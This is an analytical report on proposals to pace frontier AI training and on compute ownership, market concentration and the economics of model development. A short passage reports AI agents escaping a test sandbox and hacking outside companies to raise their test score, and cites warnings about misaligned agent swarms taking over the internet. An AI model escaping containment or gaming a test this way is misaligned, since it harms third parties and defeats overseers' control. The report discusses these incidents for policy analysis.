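# Slowing frontier AI training: its effects on market concentration, access and risk

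## The proposal to slow frontier training and the terms it uses

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2026, many leaders and employees of these companies began to argue for building the models more slowly for safety reasons. A slowdown would also affect the market. The leading companies owe their position partly to how fast they train each new model and how much they spend on it, so a change of speed could change which companies keep up.

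### Making and selling a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers through training, which takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Chips differ in performance, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

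Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text, code, images and other data and has the model predict the next fragment of it. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce them. A capable model needs a vast number of these adjustments, and each requires arithmetic on all the parameters, so developers split the work across many thousands of linked chips and run them for weeks or months.

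Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but does not reliably carry out tasks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. An automatic check, a human rater or another model scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the attempts, because the model must write many long answers to learn from the scores. Pretraining and this further training together make up a training run. Before a large run, researchers use additional compute on small runs to find out which ideas work.

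Inference is running the finished model. Each fragment of an answer takes another pass through the model's parameters, so compute costs grow with the number of customers and the length of the tasks they give it. Developers earn the money back through subscriptions and usage-based fees from businesses that build the model into their own software. In the scaling cycle, developers use this income and investors' money to pay for a larger data centre, where they train a larger model to sell in turn.

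The companies are also heavy users of their own models. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Worry about this was the main cause of the 2026 argument over slowing frontier training.

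### Where market power can arise

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two closed models from Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Customers regained access some weeks later. No government could have cut off access to an open-weight model already on thousands of private computers. Supporters of open weights see this as protection against the power of a few firms, while people who worry about misuse point out that it also means nobody can recall a dangerous model.

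Open-weight developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026).

Monopolisation here means that a few firms gain lasting power over prices, access or entry. It can happen in three layers of the AI business: chips, cloud services and models. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. The hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which own the largest data centres, hold most of the machines that others might want to rent. Google has its own chips, cloud and frontier models. Power in one layer can change without changing in another. If developers trained less and ordered fewer chips, for example, Nvidia's power over its customers might weaken while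 the market for models stayed the same.

### Two claims that can come apart

One claim about a slowdown is that it would reduce monopolisation. Another is that it would reduce risks from advanced AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of human control over the systems. People easily confuse these claims, but either could be true while the other is false.

If governments licensed only three companies to train large models and inspected them closely, accidents might well become rarer, but the three would have a protected market. If the leading companies instead paused frontier training for a year while open-weight developers caught up, customers would have more choice and probably lower prices, but criminals would have a model as good as the best, with safeguards that a competent programmer could remove. A badly designed slowdown might neither reduce risk nor widen access. If companies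 stopped releasing models but kept improving them in-house, outsiders would lose access and the dangerous work would continue.

### The debate from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published an essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, arguing that people worried about AI had dismissed the option without properly examining it. Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and the other signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive", as quoted by Longterm Wiki. No leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 another public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific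 consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

Most of these appeals came from outside the leading companies, but in 2026 the companies' own people began to make them too. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Within weeks, Felstead (2026) wrote in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to a pause. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

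A week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for limiting the pace of automated AI development, if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324.

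The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, although OpenAI spoke only of a need that might arise "at some point in the future". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that almost no one from Musk's xAI had signed, and reproduced Andrew Trask's rough tally of signatures against each company's headcount on LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 of about 5,600 employees had signed, or nearly one in ten. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a little over 10,000 employees; 350 had signed at OpenAI, about one in thirty, and 199 at Google DeepMind, about one in fifty.

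The headcounts include sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was presumably higher. Still, the great majority of employees did not sign, and about half of the three companies' signatures came from Anthropic, which had about a fifth of their combined staff.

The people running the companies agree with the proposal, but the signatories cited competitive pressure as the reason to involve a government. Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. If one of two rival developers slows down, the other gains customers by continuing at full speed. If one races, the other loses customers by slowing. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that both slowed. An outside body that could check on both and hold them to the same rule would remove the dilemma. This logic is sound but not absolute, since companies have slowed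 briefly on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own training.

The argument became public in September. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied for the US administration the same week. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

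Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond the July statement and called for slower progress now. The first reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

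Amodei also thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because that year's models were too weak to show the failures that matter and researchers would have had little to do with the extra months. Amodei argues that researchers could now study deception and cheating in real systems, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. This case is almost entirely about risk, but Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would disappoint anyone hoping to loosen the leaders' hold on the market.

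Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. Trump called the alarm a hoax. On 26 September, after a summit with China's president, he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

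Taken together, those remarks and Bessent's show a weakness in the administration's position. Bessent's objection depends on China refusing to slow down, and the obvious way to find out whether it would is to negotiate. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so talks were not entirely ruled out. Amodei and Bessent are closer than their quarrel suggests, since Amodei also wants to keep export controls and the American lead. They disagree about whether the US can give up any of that lead for the sake of caution.

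On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start".

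On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

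### Pause, slowdown and pacing

A pause stops an activity for a time. The 2023 letter is a clear example, with a threshold (GPT-4) and a minimum length (six months). A slowdown is any fall in the speed at which models improve, planned or not, such as one caused by a chip shortage. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them.

A developer that normally releases a clearly stronger model every three months would skip two models under a six-month pause. It might then resume with a bigger jump than usual if it had been collecting chips in the meantime, a stored-up capacity called a compute overhang. At half speed, it would release a new model every six months. Under pacing, the release date would depend on a rule or a check. For example, the next model might have to wait until outside evaluators had finished with the current one,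 so the gap could be three months or nine. This is close to what Amodei means when he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his version, companies would take the time they need to make a model safe, and third parties would confirm that they had.

Mowshowitz thinks the July statement drew so many signatures partly because its drafters avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and asked only for the means to act. This meant people with quite different views could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, considered the wording too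 soft for the danger.

Bessent's objection, "We can't pause," applies only in part, because the July signatories had not demanded a pause. The worry about China still applies to pacing, but less strongly, since a country that slows by a fifth loses some ground but less than one that stops.

People still use these terms loosely, even when describing the same document. Axios reported Anthropic's June proposal as a pause mechanism, and Felstead called it both a slowdown and a pause. By November Amodei was writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's delayed pretraining run could be called a pause, a slowdown or pacing. The company is pausing one stage of its work for at least six weeks, which amounts to a modest slowdown over a year, and Amodei presents the delay as a first step towards pacing.

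## How concentrated AI compute and frontier releases are

How much a slowdown could reduce the leading companies' control of AI depends on how much control they have now. Their share of compute is easier to measure than their share of models, because companies must buy chips and the firms that sell them publish their revenue. A simple count of model developers gives the developer of a modest chatbot the same weight as the developer of the best model.

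### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and progress in AI, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch bases its estimates on sales, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI uses revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each company has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia matters most because its chips make up most of the world's AI compute. It regularly tells investors that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, mainly from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending.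 Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024, but Meta's spending rose so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. If they make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, they pay 90% of the full price while the market average is 95%, so the researchers would raise their chip count by about 6% (95/90 ≈ 1.06). Epoch AI assigns all of Google's own chips (TPUs) to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group.

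Epoch AI adds up different chips by comparing each one's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, imprecise kind that AI models can tolerate, with the H100's. Its *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and software and is more accurate for training than for inference.

Epoch AI's count leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, because those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. A chip enters the data when its maker records the sale, which can be months before the chip is in use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. It assumes those chips passed through server makers and smaller cloud companies, so they do not affect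 the hyperscalers' share.

Older articles use Epoch AI's original, lower estimate that the five companies owned about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60%. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under unnamed owners. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, which probably explains the difference. The five companies owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 68% of 21 million but 71% of 20 million. Their share rose in both the original and corrected estimates.

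Google has a large lead in AI compute. It owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, compared with just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). About three-quarters of Google's total is its own TPUs, so it depends much less on Nvidia than the others do.

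The largest owner outside the five is probably CoreWeave, with about 850,000. It is a "neocloud", a newer cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Nvidia invests in neoclouds partly to stop a few large buyers from dominating its market. xAI had about 550,000 in its two Memphis data centres, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Smaller neoclouds probably hold much of the remainder, alongside research laboratories and companies such as Tesla.

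### A concentration index for compute owners

The five companies' combined share would be 71% whether one of them held nearly all of it or each held an equal part. Competition authorities therefore often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of every firm:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, and n is the number of firms. A monopolist has a share of 100, so the index is 100², or 10,000. Ten equal firms have 10% each, which gives 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

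The calculation below uses rounded versions of Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that each named company acts independently. The last two groups have ranges because their membership is unknown. Chinese companies add almost nothing if their chips are spread among many firms, and 25 points if a single firm owns them all. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of the unnamed owners should be bigger. The unnamed owners add at most 72 points, which assumes they are four companies of CoreWeave's size.

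| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17 | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75 | 8 |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 5 | 0 to 25 |
| All others | 3.4 | 17 | 0 to 72 |
| **Total** | **20** | **100** | **about 1,250 to 1,350** |

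The index is about the same as for a market of seven or eight equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and US authorities generally call a market from 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated. Google alone accounts for half of the index. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's holdings is about 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range would add between 100 and 200 points to the index, leaving it well below 1,800.

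This index measures how concentrated chip ownership is, but a startup looking for compute cares about who will rent chips out. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for itself. Suppose Google rents out half its chips, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out all of theirs, and Chinese companies serve a separate market. If the unnamed owners rent out all their chips, the index is between about 1,400 and 1,550. If they rent out half, it is between 1,800 and 1,900, and if they rent out none, it is about 2,450. These figures are rough because Microsoft and Amazon also keep some chips for their own use. Still, the rental market is probably more concentrated than ownership, and it may be highly concentrated.

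The market for cloud services in general is also concentrated. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts the three largest cloud companies at 74% of the global market in 2023. Even if the three had equal shares, the concentration index would have been at least 1,825.

The companies are also less independent than the calculation assumes. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Counting 72% of CoreWeave's chips as Microsoft's would add about 100 points to the ownership index.

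### Who uses the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI therefore estimates the compute available to each frontier developer separately from chip ownership. This estimate does not measure how much control the chip owners have over the models.

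Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million were in use if a chip takes one quarter to install, and about 12 million if it takes two. Even with the frontier divisions of Google and Meta included, the five developers probably used less than half of the running compute.

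Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provided firmer estimates in September. They cover all the compute each developer used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. xAI is listed as SpaceXAI, its name since SpaceX bought it.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
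| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38% of 16 million running chips. The three developers in the May estimate have 3.5 million, or 22%. If only 12 million chips were running, the three would have 30% and all five about half.

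The quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first estimate.

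The main source for Anthropic's compute is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI in 2025, although the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, but the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say which had more.

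These estimates leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total. They also leave out Chinese developers, which Epoch AI has not yet covered.

### Why Google's and Meta's chips are not all for frontier models

Google owns almost three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, yet Google DeepMind may have had slightly less than OpenAI. Some of the difference is delay. Of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google had bought by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 69%, or 3.4 million, were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models use about 35% of this cloud half. The other half stays inside Google, where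 DeepMind competes for chips with advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI guesses that it gets about 57% of that half. DeepMind's overall share is then:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying 46% by 3.4 million gives roughly 1.6 million. This result depends heavily on two estimates that Epoch AI acknowledges involve a lot of guesswork. DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

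Meta has no cloud customers, but it uses large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These recommender systems help bring in over $200 billion a year in advertising revenue, so Meta has a strong reason to reserve chips for them. Industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that they used 50% to 60% of the company's chips. Meta then moved sharply towards frontier AI, hiring top researchers and promising its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that the division used about 52% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents Meta had running, plus a small amount that Meta rented from others.

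Well over half of the world's AI compute is outside the five frontier developers. It runs recommender systems, open-weight models, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The five developers also use only part of their own compute for training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, so its research and training took around 5% of the world's running chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. A rule that applied only to large training runs would therefore directly cover a small part of the world's chips, although that part produces the strongest models.

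Anthropic and OpenAI's share of AI compute has probably risen since the end of 2025, because both have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX, whose own AI division is a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres, and part of the other.

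### How many companies release frontier models

By a simple count, the market for models has opened up quickly. The OECD found 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%.

The OECD also calls this market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it. The two findings are compatible, since a company can enter the market without taking many customers from the leaders. But the OECD bases this description on the high cost of entry, and it notes that data on market shares are hard to get. It has better evidence that the leaders face competition. It identified the cheapest model available at each level of quality and calls the line through these models the AI Economic Frontier.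 The number of developers with a model on that line rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models usually stay on it for only a few months.

A developer can reach the OECD's line with a modest model if no model of the same quality is cheaper. The eight developers therefore include some that compete mainly on price, and customers who need the most capable model have fewer than eight to choose from.

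The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better guide to which companies lead. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. Since the start of 2024, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held the highest score. Meta and xAI have not, although both had more than half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A large supply of compute may be necessary to lead, but it has not been enough for Meta and xAI.

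The lead among frontier models changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed 17 times, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

These figures overstate turnover among companies because they count a company overtaking itself. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3-pro as the next record-setter after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 161, becoming the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the lead between the release of OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and the release of Claude Fable 5.

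The top models' scores are close. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point is a little under a month of progress. Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was still better at software engineering, so a buyer's best choice depended on the task.

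By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Only a few companies are at the very top, but they compete hard, and none has kept a long lead since GPT-4. If every company at the frontier slowed equally, the same three might stay in front while competing less with each other. The ECI covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best model for its own use could be ahead without the index showing it.

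### The United States and China

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 was American by Epoch AI's classification, which counts London-based Google DeepMind as American. Over the same period, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so this gap helps show how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

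In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database, up to August 2026, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Where a model had developers in several countries, Poleg divided its compute equally between them. The total includes only notable models with a compute estimate, so small national projects are probably missing, but they would add little because frontier training runs are so much larger.

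According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies officially own just over 5%. Smuggled chips could account for the difference, since adding Epoch AI's estimate of them would raise the Chinese-owned share to between 6.5% and 13%. The Chinese shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which US export rules allowed as of early 2026.

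Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the frontier with roughly a seventh of the compute installed in the United States. American companies use much of their compute for cloud customers, advertising and other work, so the gap in compute for training frontier models may be narrower than seven to one. Epoch AI has not yet published estimates for individual Chinese developers that would show whether it is.

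## How owning compute gives control over advanced models

Compute gives control over advanced models through money and contracts. A developer needs a great deal of compute to train a model before the first sale, and the amount it has then limits how many customers it can serve. Income from those customers pays for more compute. A developer that rents its chips must also reach terms with the companies that own them. Owning chips is not enough to put a company in the lead, as Meta and xAI have found.

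### Training costs and natural monopoly

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Ord (2025) compared this with the software business in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Companies with such costs set low prices to attract customers, because each new customer spreads the upfront cost more thinly, and their industries tend to end up with only a few firms.

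The extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing an amount q, the condition is

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of splitting the market's output between two firms. Suppose a firm has a fixed cost F and a constant cost c for each customer:

C(q) = F + cq

If one firm serves everybody, it pays F once. A second firm would have to pay F again, adding exactly F to the industry's costs, so the condition always holds.

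Suppose developing a model costs $3 billion and serving a customer for a year costs $100. A single developer with 100 million customers has an average cost of $130 per customer, of which $30 pays for development. If two developers split those customers equally, each has an average cost of $160, and if ten do, it is $400. A small developer therefore has to charge more than a large one for the same quality, or lose money.

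The full fixed cost of training a new version of a frontier model is probably in the billions of dollars, as Konwinski estimates in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

Still, AI models differ from textbook natural monopolies such as water pipes. Pipes last for decades, while a frontier model usually holds the lead for weeks. Developers must pay the fixed cost repeatedly, which gives challengers more chances to overtake, provided they can afford to keep trying. Customers also care which model they get, so when one is better at mathematics and another at software engineering, having both may be worth the cost of developing two.

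The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the number of developers. If the industry earns G a year after paying to serve its customers, and each competitor must spend F a year on development, then at most G/F equal firms can cover their costs. With G at $60 billion and F at $15 billion, the market can support four. The limit falls if F grows faster than G.

It is not clear whether spending on developing models or on access to them is growing faster. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reported in late 2024 that the compute used for frontier models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years. Spending on development has grown more slowly than that, because chips have become cheaper for a given amount of compute. Payments for access to models tripled in 2025 to more than $37 billion, according to Menlo Ventures figures cited in Ramzanali and Wheeler's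 *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

### Compute as a limit on research and sales

A research team with more chips can try more ideas at once and find out sooner which ones fail. A developer with little compute has to choose its few experiments well, and a wrong guess takes up a larger part of its year.

Once training ends, a developer can use the training chips to serve customers. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. The number of copies is the number of available chips divided by the number each copy needs, so a developer with half as many chips as a rival can do half as much work for customers, even if its model is just as good.

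Developers sometimes ration access to their models because they lack compute. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a very fast version of the model, running on Cerebras chips, that only selected customers could use until the company added capacity. When Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model in July 2026, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it for the first week, and then had to buy credits. Anthropic did not explain the limit, but a shortage of compute is a likely reason.

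Size brings other advantages. A developer can sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers instead of training one for each. Customers' use of a model can produce data for improving it, and people who have learned one system are reluctant to switch. INET also describes "intelligence feedback loops", in which the company with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. In 2024 that was mostly a prediction. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic's rivals also had strong coding models, so the effect need not favour only one company.

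### The months in which a model pays for itself

Dean Ball, who was at OpenAI by the time of the July statement on pacing, argued in June 2026 that each model has to earn back its cost before competitors catch up. In a passage quoted by Willison, he said that developers recover a significant fraction of the training cost in the few months after release. After that, the model is no longer at the frontier and its profit margin shrinks, so in his view every week of delay uses up part of this short period.

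Suppose a model that cost $3 billion earns $600 million a month after serving costs until rivals match it five months later, and $100 million a month from then on. If the developer releases it on time, it earns back its cost just as rivals catch up. If the developer releases it a month late and rivals keep to their schedule, it earns only $2.4 billion before they catch up, leaving $600 million less for the next data centre. If everyone is a month late, the developer still gets its five good months, only later. The cost of a delay therefore depends mainly on whether competitors are delayed too, which also matters for how a general slowdown would affect profits.

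OpenAI's prices show how quickly a model loses its premium. The company said GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the series it announced in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A developer that did not lower its prices would have lost customers to OpenAI, which presumably cut its own prices because competitors would have cut theirs anyway.

Ball also pointed out that investors are paying for data centres because they assume American AI companies can sell to the whole world. Nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred companies approved by the US government. The size of the market thus affects both the industry's profits and how much compute it can buy.

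### When running a model becomes expensive

Ball's argument and the natural monopoly argument both depend on serving being cheap compared with training. Ord examined what happens if that changes. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which uses more compute per answer. Drawing on work by Epoch AI, Ord estimated that a tenfold increase in inference compute could improve performance about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The gains mostly come on tasks that need long, methodical reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, and often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute.

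If each customer needs ten times as much inference, the yearly serving cost in the earlier example rises from $100 to $1,000 per customer. The average cost per customer is then $1,030 for one developer serving all 100 million customers and $1,060 for each of two developers serving half of them. The cost disadvantage of being half the size falls from 23% to 3%. Ord concluded that smaller developers might be able to compete in such a market.

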